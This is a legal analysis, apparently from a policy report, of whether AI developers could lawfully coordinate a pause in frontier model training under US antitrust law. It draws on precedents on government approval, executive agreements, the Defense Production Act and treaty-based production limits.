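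The drivers in *D'Augusta* failed to support their claim, but a larger case is now testing it. Since 2024, consumers, businesses and local governments have accused eight American shale oil producers, including Occidental, Diamondback, Hess and Pioneer, of holding back production to raise prices. The producers deny wrongdoing and asked Judge Matthew Garcia in New Mexico to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that it would draw him into foreign policy and the workings of OPEC.

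Garcia refused to dismiss the price-fixing claims against the US shale producers on 31 August 2026. PYMNTS's *US Shale Producers Must Face Oil Price-Fixing Claims, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that he emphasised that the main allegation was an agreement among the American defendants, not one with OPEC members or foreign governments. He also found the alleged agreement plausible. According to MLex's *Shale oil companies fail to dismiss US price-fixing case* (2026), he relied on the producers' reduced relative output together with allegations about market structure, communications, common ownership and "anomalous output decisions".

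The case was still pending in the autumn of 2026. Berger Montague, a firm representing the plaintiffs, says in *In re Shale Oil Antitrust Litigation* that 49 of the 54 counts survived at least in part. One producer, Expand Energy, no longer faces the Sherman Act claim. Garcia ordered a limited exchange of evidence on whether he has authority over Hess, Hess's chief executive, and Pioneer. He has not decided whether the producers made an agreement or whether anyone paid more because of it.

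Plaintiffs challenging a pause could copy this approach. If two or more American developers joined the pause, plaintiffs could build their case on the agreement between those developers and say as little as possible about China. That would be harder in the twelve-month example, where the only American developer could have agreed only with a foreign company. But a private Chinese developer is not a foreign state, and a court can decide whether an American company made a deal with it without ruling on Chinese policy. If the Chinese government itself negotiated the terms and made its own order conditional on American cuts, the American developer could compare its position with the first half of *D'Augusta*.

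### Comity for a company in California

An American developer could also ask the judge to weigh the comity factors in its favour. Most of them would count against it.

| Consideration | American developer in California | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with foreign law | The Chinese order does not bind it, so it can refuse to sign and still obey both countries | Hearing the case |
| Nationality and place of conduct | It is American, and it took its decisions and halted its training mainly in the United States | Hearing the case |
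| Harm to American commerce | It could foresee that its own American customers would get better models later | Hearing the case |
| Remedies elsewhere | American subscribers have little prospect of compensation from a Chinese or European court | Hearing the case |
| Enforcement | Its assets are within the court's reach | Hearing the case |
| Reciprocity | The United States could hardly object if a Chinese court applied Chinese law to a Chinese company that had joined a pause freely | Hearing the case |
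| Foreign relations | A judgment might end a pause that China supports | Dismissal, if China objects |

Conflict, nationality and reciprocity favoured dismissal in the vitamin C case, but all three weigh against dismissal for the American developer. Only foreign relations might still help it, and a judge would probably not consider that factor without a true conflict between US and foreign law.

The foreign relations argument is still serious. China might say that it ordered its developer to stop only because the Americans would stop too, and that a US judgment against the American developer would wreck the arrangement just as one against the Chinese developer would. The argument would carry much more weight if the US government agreed. But enforcers have not always put diplomacy first. In *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, O'Keefe studied twelve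 antitrust cases with national security or foreign policy implications and found that economic considerations had gained weight over time in cases where they conflicted with those concerns.

### Can one member's protection cover another?

The most helpful precedent for the American developer may be the Venezuelan oil case. Venezuelan officials gave their orders to the two producers, not to the trader Amoco, but Judge Wright excused Amoco as well. Amoco had little choice, however, because it had no oil to deliver once the producers withheld theirs. The American developer would have more choice, because a Chinese order would not stop it from using its computers in California.

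The American developer might also argue that it could not have conspired with a company that had no choice. Wright's reasoning gives this some support, since he treated a compelled company's acts as in effect those of its government. But in criminal cases, US courts have allowed people to be convicted of conspiring with someone immune from prosecution, such as a foreign diplomat. The compulsion defence is similar if it excuses only the company that obeyed the order. Federal enforcers take that view in their commodity example, where only Gamma's producers have the defence.

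American companies have a better argument if the regulator ordered the Chinese developer to reach an agreement with foreign rivals. The developer cannot carry out such an order alone, so if US law forbids every American company to sign, dismissing the claims against the developer achieves little for China. A court that wanted to respect Chinese policy might therefore see a reason to excuse both sides of the agreement. But any government could then exempt American companies from US law by ordering its own companies to make deals with them. *Sisal* and *Continental Ore* suggest that the Supreme Court would not accept that.

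### Who pays when one defendant leaves?

The American developer has a financial reason to care what happens to its partners. Under joint and several liability, each conspirator is liable for the whole judgment, so a plaintiff can sue only one of them.

In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a construction company accused Texas Industries, a concrete maker, of fixing prices with three competitors but sued only Texas Industries. Counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the plaintiff had selected it "as the target". Texas Industries wanted the three competitors to pay a share of any damages, a right known as contribution. The justices left the question to Congress, holding that neither the antitrust statutes nor federal common law gave courts a basis for creating such a right, as Jones summarised the decision in *Antitrust—No Judicially Creatable Right of Contribution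 Among Antitrust Defendants*.

Supporters of contribution think it is unfair for one company to pay for everyone. Opponents reply that the risk of paying all the damages deters companies from joining cartels and encourages defendants to settle. Reasoner told a federal commission that scholars and members of Congress had debated the subject at length (*Prepared Statement of Harry M. Reasoner*, 2005). In 2007 the commission recommended a change, but Congress has not made one.

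Suppose the twelve-month pause cost American customers $100 million, which the court trebles to $300 million. If the European developer has settled for $20 million, the court deducts that sum after trebling, so the American and Chinese developers owe $280 million between them. If the court deducted the settlement first, it would treble only $80 million, and they would owe $240 million.

The order in which damages are trebled and settlements deducted can make a large difference. In the vitamin C case, trebling the jury's $54.1 million verdict before deducting the $33.5 million in settlements leaves $128.8 million, not counting legal fees, while deducting the settlements first leaves $61.8 million.

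The plaintiffs could collect all $280 million from the American developer even if the Chinese developer remained in the case, and they would probably try, because the American developer's assets are easier to reach. The American developer could not then recover a share from either partner. If the court dismissed the Chinese developer, the American one would be the only company left to pay. Each defendant is therefore under pressure to settle before the others do, since a cheap early settlement leaves the remaining defendants liable for the rest of the damages.

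Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to divide any judgment. Defendants in large antitrust cases often sign such agreements. For a pause, the developers would have to sign theirs before anyone had sued, and a plaintiff might present it as evidence that they knew the pause could be illegal. The American developer might also struggle to enforce the agreement in China.

### Losses on the Chinese developer's sales

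Suppose $60 million of the $100 million loss fell on the American developer's customers, $10 million on the European developer's and $30 million on the Chinese developer's. Whether the American developer has to pay the last $30 million could depend on why the Chinese developer left the case.

If the foreign partner was dismissed because the court had no jurisdiction over it, the American developer would normally remain liable for the full loss, since conspirators answer for what they did together even when one of them is not in court. Dismissal on this ground may also be harder to get than it appears. In *D'Augusta*, the Ninth Circuit repeated that courts should look at a corporate antitrust defendant's dealings with the whole country, not only with the state where the plaintiff sued.

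If the Chinese developer won on compulsion, the plaintiffs would say that the defense excused only that developer and that the agreement was still illegal. The American developer could answer that the agreement did not cause the $30 million loss, because the Chinese developer would have obeyed its regulator even without the agreement and its customers would have waited just as long. That answer would be strong if China had decided on the halt independently, but weaker if China had issued the order only after the American developer agreed to join, because the plaintiffs could then argue that the agreement had led to the order.

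A dismissal based on prescriptive comity would help the American developer most. The court would have decided that the Sherman Act did not cover the Chinese developer's conduct, so the Chinese developer's customers would arguably have bought from a company outside the illegal conspiracy. Some plaintiffs in that position claim that a cartel let outsiders raise their prices too, a theory known as umbrella damages. Courts disagree about such claims, and the Ninth Circuit rejected one in a petroleum case in 1982.

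No court appears to have decided how to treat the sales of a foreign company dismissed on comity grounds. If the judge excluded the $30 million, the remaining $70 million loss would treble to $210 million. After subtracting the European settlement, the American developer would owe $190 million instead of $280 million.

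## Can the White House approve a pause without Congress?

An American developer that might have to pay every participant's share of the damages would want its own government's approval before joining a pause. The President can ask developers to slow down, negotiate with Beijing and Brussels, and tell the Department of Justice not to sue. But he cannot cancel a subscriber's right to treble damages, because Congress created that right, and he cannot stop state attorneys general from suing. Several presidents have still encouraged competitors to limit what they sold, and the companies' antitrust risk afterwards depended mostly on whether Congress had authorised the arrangement or a foreign government had ordered it.

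### Gasoline and the New Deal

The leading case on official approval is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In 1933 Congress let industries write codes of fair competition, which were exempt from antitrust law if the President approved them. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, ran the code for oil. He encouraged a committee under Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, to help stabilise the price of gasoline, which a glut of crude had pushed down.

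In early 1935 the large oil companies in the Midwest began buying surplus gasoline from small refiners, who would otherwise have dumped it on the market. Each large company bought from particular refiners, known as its "dancing partners". The Supreme Court struck down the 1933 statute that May, but the companies kept buying into 1936.

A jury convicted the companies of fixing prices. They argued that federal officials had known about and approved the purchases. Justice Douglas replied that the companies gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it, because Congress had specified how to obtain an exemption and the companies had not followed that procedure. Any approval would also have lapsed with the statute.

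Douglas was writing about tacit approval by officials, but his reasoning also covers an open request from the President, because it depends on what Congress authorised rather than on the official's seniority. Thirty years later, the steel industry came closer to testing the effect of a presidential request.

### The steel letters

American steel imports rose from about 1.2 million tons in 1957 to nearly 18 million in 1968, mostly from Japan and Europe. Members of Congress proposed mandatory quotas. As the D.C. Circuit's *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger* (1974) recounts, the Johnson administration feared that quotas would provoke retaliation and be hard to remove. It also decided against asking foreign governments for official limits, because these would have been politically awkward for those governments. Instead, the State Department spent the second half of 1968 in talks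 with the foreign steelmakers.

The result was a voluntary restraint arrangement, in which foreign producers limit their exports at the request of the US government. The Japanese and European producers' associations wrote to the Secretary of State that they intended to keep shipments below stated tonnages from 1969 to 1971. In May 1972 they extended the limits to the end of 1974, and British producers joined them. Japan's limit for 1972 was about 6.5 million tons and the Europeans' was about 8 million, and both were to rise by 2.5 per cent in each of the next two years.

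In each letter, the producers stated their assumptions that none of them would be disadvantaged relative to the others, that the United States would not impose its own restrictions, and that the arrangement broke no American law. The letters included no penalties. When producers shipped too much in 1969 and 1972, they held talks with American officials and accepted lower limits for the following year.

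Consumers Union sued the State Department and American and foreign steel producers in 1972. It claimed that the arrangement violated section 1 and that the State Department had bypassed the procedures Congress had set for restricting imports. It then agreed, "for reasons best known to itself" as the appeals court later put it, to dismiss the antitrust claim "with prejudice", which meant it could not bring that claim again.

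### What the two courts decided

In January 1973, Judge Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declared in *Consumers Union of U. S., Inc. v. William P. Rogers* (1973) that the executive branch had no power to exempt the steel arrangements from the antitrust laws, and that they were not exempt. He also declared that the executive could make such arrangements with foreign companies without using the statutory import procedures, provided they did not violate laws such as the Sherman Act. He acknowledged that the antitrust claim was no longer before him and did not order anyone to stop, but he said there were "very serious questions" about whether the arrangements were legal.

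The D.C. Circuit upheld the second declaration by two votes to one and set aside the first. Judge McGowan said there had been no dispute about exemptions to decide, because nothing showed that the executive had claimed to grant one. The Department of Justice had told the trial court that it had given nobody an assurance of immunity. McGowan did not say that Gesell was wrong about exemptions.

On the remaining question, McGowan reasoned that Congress had regulated import limits that the government could enforce, and these limits were not enforceable. The President had only warned an industry, as presidents often do, that he might act if it did not restrain itself. McGowan wrote that this was lawful whether or not the producers "run afoul of the antitrust laws in the manner of their response".

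Judge Leventhal dissented because he thought the letters were in effect negotiated agreements, since companies that have fought for American customers do not give them up without getting something in return. Congress had let presidents restrict imports only after investigations in which the affected interests could comment, and steel buyers never got that chance. He warned that if the law treated detailed letters like a speech, a president could arrange similar ones in any industry, domestic or foreign.

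So neither court decided whether the steelmakers had broken section 1. Gesell's statement that the President cannot grant exemptions has no legal force, though *Socony-Vacuum* supports it. The ruling probably allows the President to ask developers to stop training, but it does not protect them if they respond by making an agreement with one another.

If the President asked the three developers in the twelve-month example for similar letters, and each promised to stop if the other two did, a plaintiff would present the letters as the agreement itself. Each developer would be safer if it decided independently of the others' promises, but few would stop without those promises.

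### Congress protects the steelmakers

Other steel buyers could still have sued for treble damages after Consumers Union gave up its claim. Congress removed that risk in the Trade Act of 1974, which President Ford signed on 3 January 1975. The provision, still in the U.S. Code as *Voluntary limitations on exports of steel to United States*, protects anyone who negotiated, joined or carried out a steel arrangement from damages and penalties under federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

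Congress protected participants only if they had acted at the request of the Secretary of State or his delegate before the Act became law, and only if the arrangement had ended by 1 January 1975, two days before Ford signed the Act. The protection did not cover future arrangements, so the next administration that wanted foreign companies to restrain their exports had to find another way to limit the antitrust risk.

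Congress has also created procedures that companies can use in advance. American authorities can settle some complaints about unfairly priced imports through agreements that fix prices or quantities. *Petitioning and Settling Trade Cases* (Spak, Jasinski and colleagues, 2024) explains that federal enforcers treat these settlements as implicitly immune from antitrust law because the trade statute could not work otherwise. The immunity does not cover conduct that goes beyond the statutory procedure. No comparable procedure exists for limits on AI training.

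### Why Tokyo gave the order in 1981

In 1981 the Reagan administration wanted fewer Japanese cars in the American market. This time the Japanese government took formal responsibility for restricting exports. On 1 May its Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the year beginning in April. The ministry would divide the total among the carmakers and give each a written directive. If a company threatened to exceed its share, the ministry could require export licences.

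The Japanese ambassador asked how American antitrust law would treat this. Attorney General William French Smith replied within a week that the Department of Justice believed companies that complied would not violate it. He thought American courts would probably agree, because the Japanese government had compelled the conduct.

The form of the order mattered for three reasons. First, each carmaker could point to a directive from its government, whereas the steelmakers' associations had written their own promises, so their letters were evidence of an agreement among competitors. Second, the ministry divided the quota itself, so the carmakers did not need to negotiate market shares with one another. Third, the threat of export licensing gave the carmakers a reason to obey, while the State Department had no means of punishing a steelmaker.

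Smith's letter did not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and no court appears to have tested it. A plaintiff could have argued that the carmakers welcomed a limit that let them charge more, or that Japan had acted only because Washington wanted it to. Judge Cogan accepted the first argument in the vitamin C case. The second is weaker, because an order can be compulsory regardless of why the government issued it.

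In a pause, the Chinese government could do as Japan's did and give each Chinese developer its own written limit, with a penalty for exceeding it. The US government could then write a letter like Smith's. That would make the Chinese developers much safer from antitrust liability, but an American developer has no foreign directive to obey in California.

### Potatoes from Canada

A president might try to protect American companies through an executive agreement, an international agreement made without the Senate consent that a treaty requires. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, considered one in *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953).

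In 1948, the US government was supporting the price of American potatoes and did not want cheap Canadian imports to undermine it. Canada agreed, in an exchange of notes, to allow exports of seed potatoes only if the American importer promised that nobody would divert them for use as food. Capps, a Virginia importer, gave its Canadian supplier that promise and then sold a shipload to a grocery chain. The US government sued Capps for damages.

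Judge Parker ruled that the agreement with Canada was void. Congress had provided a procedure for restricting such imports, beginning with a Tariff Commission investigation, and the President had not followed it. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1955 on other grounds and did not decide whether the agreement was valid. *Capps* therefore binds only courts in the Fourth Circuit, but the principle that a president cannot use an executive agreement to override a statute has wide support. An executive agreement directing American developers to make a pact that section 1 forbids would conflict with a statute more directly than the potato agreement did.

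The steel arrangement survived because nobody had to obey it, whereas in *Capps* the government went to court to enforce the promise behind the potato agreement. This also creates a practical problem for a pause, because developers would want a firm commitment from their rivals before they stopped training, and that is harder for a president to arrange alone than a voluntary one.

The President could not easily avoid the need for Congress by ordering American developers to stop training. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. An order to stop training would also need a statute authorizing it, and Congress has not expressly given the President that power.

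### An oil consortium for Iran

The Eisenhower administration did more than make a request. Iran had nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and after the 1953 coup the administration wanted American companies to help return Iranian oil to the market. At the time, the Department of Justice was suing five of those companies, including Socony-Vacuum, over an alleged worldwide oil cartel.

In January 1954 Attorney General Herbert Brownell advised that the planned consortium would not in itself be an unreasonable restraint of trade, given the national security interests involved. The five companies took part alongside British, Dutch and French ones. The cartel suit continued, but the government did not use it to challenge the consortium.

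This is the closest precedent for White House approval of a pause, because American companies joined foreign competitors in managing output with the Attorney General's approval. Its legal value is limited, because Brownell gave his opinion of what the law permitted and no court reviewed it. The Supreme Court has since held in *Professional Engineers* that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous, which makes a national security argument harder to sustain in a private suit.

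The White House can also change its position. O'Keefe describes how the government suspended an antitrust case against United Fruit, a banana company active in Guatemala, for foreign policy reasons, and revived it when it wanted to appear unfriendly to the company. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, so the next president's Department of Justice could bring a case over a pause that the previous president approved.

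Official approval would still help in a criminal trial, because courts are reluctant to let the government punish people for conduct that responsible officials told them was lawful. Similarly, Judge Leventhal would have applied his ruling in the steel case only to future conduct, to protect companies that had relied on the State Department. Official approval is a weaker defense against a subscriber who sues for damages, because the subscriber never told the companies that their conduct was lawful.

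The President's involvement might also keep some claims out of court, as it did in *D'Augusta*, but it would not block a claim that the companies had made their own agreement.

### What the government can offer in 2026

The most direct tool is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice before they carry it out, and the Division states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Division can still sue later, although according to its rules it has never brought criminal charges over a plan it had cleared after full disclosure. Because the companies must describe the plan in detail and the Division normally publishes its answer, a refusal to clear the plan would give plaintiffs a document they could use against the companies.

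The agencies could also address AI safety in the new guidelines they are considering on competitor collaboration. Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI developers. Felstead also suggests that the guidelines explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, proposed that the agencies presume genuine AI research ventures to be good for competition if they are reasonably limited to work such as research and testing.

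A statute that Congress last broadened substantially in 1993 already gives joint research ventures some antitrust protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the antitrust agencies are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. A pause would almost certainly not qualify, because the statute excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information.

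Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. In 1951 nineteen American oil companies used a voluntary agreement under it to replace the supplies lost when Iran's exports stopped, and federal officials used section 708 again in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. The procedure has four main steps:

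1. The President, or an official acting for him, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials call the companies together, chair their meetings and keep records.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts for up to five years.

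A company that keeps to the agreement then has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. Congress added much of this procedure in 1975. In a memo from that year, held by the Ford Library, the White House complained of "a host of administrative procedures". Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, nothing else in the Act confers antitrust immunity.

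Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the expiry clause exempts section 708. A lapse could still cause trouble, because the Act defines "national defense" in one of the sections that would expire.

A pause is a doubtful fit for section 708. The section's title refers to preparedness and expanding production and supply, and a pause does the opposite. Developers could reply that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a sufficiently capable model might attack. That argument would be strongest for a short halt in response to a specific danger. Including a Chinese developer would also be difficult, because the government would have to invite a company from a strategic rival into an agreement meant to strengthen American defence.

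| Form of approval | Department of Justice | Federal Trade Commission | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support from the President | Unlikely to sue while he is in office | Free to sue | Free to sue | Free to sue |
| Business review letter | Unlikely to sue, but may change its mind | Free to sue | Free to sue | Free to sue |
| New joint guidelines | Likely to follow them | Likely to follow them | Free to sue | Free to sue |
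| Section 708 agreement | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence |
| Statute like the one for steel | No liability | No liability | No liability | No liability |

### The argument over a waiver

None of this had been offered when Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" in September 2026. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which is legally the riskier position. If the companies only exchange safety test results, they may not need an exemption. If they agree on how fast to develop models, starting before they have one lengthens the period for which they could owe damages. Stan reports that both men's remarks are now part of the case in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

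The first official reaction came three days after Amodei's essay, when Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would make matters worse. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, and he noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

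The administration later used similar language. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Department of Justice had been cautious even before the essay. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but warned companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

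Ferguson's objection applies more to some kinds of pause than to others. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict the leading developers most and leave smaller ones free to catch up. But a pause would also stop rivals from overtaking the leaders' existing models, and expensive testing or licensing rules could keep newcomers out permanently.

Amodei's request covered safety conversations, but Stan reports that he also wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need a waiver. Joint safety work that leaves each company free to set its own pace carries less legal risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that companies have more room for such work than the waiver debate suggests. Felstead (2026) had made a similar point in March in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, saying that policymakers already had the tools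 to reassure developers.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing the release of new capabilities. It also asked whether existing law already allows such cooperation or the agencies need to give clearer guidance. Guidance would suit joint testing and warnings about dangerous behaviour, where the legal risk is already modest, but it would not stop subscribers from suing over a joint limit on training.

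Neither agency can waive other people's claims, so only Congress could enact a waiver that covers private suits. The steel provision shows that such a waiver could be very narrow. Congress could protect only the developers that joined a named pause at the request of a named official, and only until a fixed date.

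## Could a treaty make coordinated training limits lawful?

A treaty could make a common training limit lawful in the United States, but Congress would almost certainly have to pass a statute as well. If governments set the limit and each developer simply obeys, there is no agreement for section 1 to forbid. But developers need an exemption if governments tell them to settle a limit among themselves. Congress has used the first design to carry out an international agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the second to carry out one on oil emergencies.

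### How a treaty becomes American law

The President can ratify a treaty once two-thirds of the senators present have consented. The Constitution makes treaties, like acts of Congress, the supreme law of the land, but courts apply only some treaties directly. These self-executing treaties work like statutes as soon as they take effect. Other treaties bind the United States towards other countries, but courts cannot enforce their obligations until Congress passes a statute making them domestic law.

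The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him he could contact his consulate, which a treaty required it to do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a review of their cases. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three.

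Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts read those words as a promise of future action by governments, not an instruction to judges. The Court also gave weight to the executive branch's consistent view that the treaties created no law enforceable in American courts. Bush could not make the treaties enforceable himself, because only Congress can turn a treaty of this kind into domestic law.

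When a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, courts apply whichever came later. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Coast Guard had seized a liquor-carrying British ship 11.5 miles off Massachusetts. A 1922 statute allowed officers to board ships within 12 miles of the coast, but a 1924 treaty with Britain allowed it only within an hour's sailing distance, which for this ship was 10 miles. Congress had re-enacted the statute in 1930, but the Supreme Court still applied the treaty because Congress had not clearly expressed a wish to override it.

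A self-executing treaty on AI training could override the Sherman Act of 1890 because the later law prevails when a treaty and a statute conflict. But the treaty would need wording that judges could apply to companies, such as a clause giving antitrust immunity to any developer that observed the limit. Treaties on weapons and pollution usually address governments instead, and when the Senate consents to a treaty, it often declares that the treaty is not self-executing. Under the usual view, a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, so a training ban with criminal penalties would need an act of Congress.

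A treaty in which countries only promised to limit training later would not change the Sherman Act. Suppose the United States ratified such a treaty in March and Congress passed the implementing statute the following January. If the three developers in the twelve-month example jointly stopped training in April, no American law would require them to stop for the first nine months. A subscriber could sue over that period, and the developers' only defense would be that they had expected a law.

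### Who fixes the limit?

In 1980 voters in Berkeley, California, adopted rent control. Landlords argued that it was price fixing because they would all have to observe the rent ceilings. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the case that Judge Wesley cited in his vitamin C dissent. Justice Marshall accepted that landlords who had agreed among themselves to stabilise rents would have broken the law, even if they had meant to help their tenants. But the city had imposed these ceilings on its own authority, so there was no agreement among the landlords.

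The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *324 Liquor v. Duffy* (1987). New York required liquor shops to charge at least 112 per cent of the wholesaler's posted bottle price. A wholesaler could post a price of $10 a bottle while selling by the case at $8 a bottle, and the shop still had to charge at least $11.20. The state did not set the posted prices or review whether they were reasonable. The Court held that the law conflicted with section 1 because New York was enforcing prices that private companies had chosen.

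*324 Liquor* was about a state law, which must give way to a federal statute such as the Sherman Act. The Sherman Act would not automatically override a federal AI statute, because Congress can permit what it previously prohibited. A court would ask whether Congress had meant to permit the developers' agreement. The case is still a useful guide to when a restraint remains private despite a government's support.

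Under *Fisher*, a statute that banned training runs above 10^26 operations for twelve months would not raise a section 1 problem, even if every developer had wanted it. Felstead calls a binding statute the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

Suppose Congress invited the leading laboratories to negotiate a cap, file it with the Commerce Department and pay fines if they exceeded it. The laboratories would choose the limit and the government would only enforce it, much as New York did with liquor prices. They would have a better defence if Congress had ordered them to agree, because Congress is unlikely to have ordered an agreement that it still prohibited. Even then, as with a foreign government's order, a court might not excuse terms that went beyond what Congress required.

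Developers can lobby officials over a government training limit, but they would take more antitrust risk if a private body wrote the standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep a plastic rival out of a model safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code, and the plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. Although state and local governments routinely adopted the code, the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying protected from antitrust claims. An AI industry body that wrote a training cap for governments to copy could face a similar claim.

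### Ozone: the government hands out the shares

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how governments can limit production worldwide without asking competitors to agree. Industrial countries promised to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level and to halve it by the late 1990s. The Protocol bound countries, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied it to American companies in August 1988, using a power Congress had given it in the Clean Air Act eleven years earlier.

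The EPA gave each producer and importer allowances based on its 1986 business, and nobody could produce or import CFCs without them. In 1990 Congress wrote a timetable into the Act that required production to fall to 85 per cent of the 1986 level in 1991 and 50 per cent in 1995, and to end by 2000. Congress also told the EPA to speed up the timetable if the countries tightened the Protocol. They did, and the EPA brought the deadline for ending most production forward from 2000 to the end of 1995.

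Five American companies made CFCs when the limits began. If they had negotiated the same cuts privately, they would have formed an output cartel. Because the EPA fixed every company's share, they had nothing to negotiate and needed no antitrust exemption. Companies could trade allowances, but the seller had to give up slightly more than the buyer received, so each trade reduced total production. Antitrust law still applied to anything they did beyond complying. For example, two producers that agreed to leave allowances unused could have faced a section 1 claim.

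A regulator could allocate computing power for training in the same way. But the danger from training may come mainly from the largest runs, whereas a ton of CFCs does the same damage whoever makes it. A developer could use a yearly allowance to train a hundred small models or one very large one. A cap on the size of each run would therefore suit a pause better, perhaps with allowances for the smaller runs that remained legal.

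If an international body adjusted a training cap after the United States ratified the treaty, American courts might not enforce the change. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the EPA had allowed more production of methyl bromide, a pesticide, than the Protocol's member countries had agreed to at a meeting. The D.C. Circuit held that decisions the members made after the United States ratified the Protocol were not law that American courts could enforce. It added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body. The faster CFC timetable avoided this problem because Congress had told an American agency to adopt it.

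### Oil: companies coordinate under supervision

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program. They promised to hold emergency stocks, and to cut demand and share oil if supplies fell by at least 7 per cent. Oil companies had the tankers and knew where each cargo was going, so governments could not easily share the oil themselves. The companies would have to exchange confidential information and decide together who supplied whom, which risked violating section 1.

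The United States joined by executive agreement. Congress supplied the antitrust protection in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Under section 6272 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, a company has a defence against federal antitrust claims, and claims under similar state laws, for helping to develop or carry out an approved plan. The safeguards are extensive:

- The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission take part from the beginning and can propose alternatives that do less harm to competition.
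- No company may carry out a plan until the Attorney General approves it, after consulting the Commission.
- A full-time federal employee must attend the meetings, and there must be a full record of them.
- The defence covers only actions that an approved plan specifies or reasonably contemplates, and a company must prove that its own actions qualify.
- A company loses the defence if it acted in order to injure competition.
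- The Attorney General can revoke approval at any time, but only for future conduct.

A separate provision protects companies from breach of contract claims if they failed to deliver mainly because they were carrying out a plan during an emergency. AI developers would need similar protection, because a halt could cause them to breach contracts with cloud suppliers or large customers.

This is the better model for a limit that laboratories help to negotiate. An AI version could let developers share evidence of a dangerous capability, agree to suspend similar training runs and decide how to resume them, with officials present throughout. It would fit a pause better than section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

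The precedent is weaker in practice than on paper. Members never activated the formal oil-sharing system in the agreement's first fifty years, preferring to release stocks together. Congress was also helping companies distribute scarce oil during a shortage that others had caused. In a pause, the developers would create the shortage themselves, which is harder to justify to customers and legislators.

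### What if Congress forgets the exemption?

Congress might pass a statute on AI training without mentioning antitrust law. Courts are reluctant to conclude that one statute has silently displaced another, but they sometimes do. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to inflate the cost of shares in newly listed technology companies. The Supreme Court dismissed the claims because securities law and antitrust law were clearly incompatible in that setting. It considered four things:

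1. whether a regulator had authority over the conduct
2. whether the regulator had used that authority
3. whether applying both bodies of law risked conflicting requirements
4. whether the conduct was central to what the regulator supervised.

The banks won even though the Court assumed their conduct also broke the securities rules. Banks have to cooperate to sell new shares, and the line between lawful and unlawful cooperation was too fine to leave to juries around the country. Developers could make a similar argument if an AI regulator approved some kinds of coordination and forbade others. The argument would be weaker in the first months of a new statute, before the regulator had supervised anything.

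A single clause can also defeat the argument. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 says that it does not change how the antitrust laws apply, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court held that this clause ruled out implied immunity. Legislators who distrusted AI companies might well insist on the same clause, which could defeat a cap that the developers negotiated, though it would do little harm to one that the government set.

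| How the statute sets the limit | Must developers agree with one another? | Antitrust position without an express defence |
|---|---|---|
| Congress or an agency fixes one cap | No | Safe if they only obey |
| An agency gives each developer an allowance | No | Safe if they only obey, but private deals over allowances remain open to challenge |
| Developers propose a cap that an agency can change or reject | Yes | Uncertain, and better if the agency supervises closely |
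| Developers settle the cap and an agency enforces it | Yes | Exposed |

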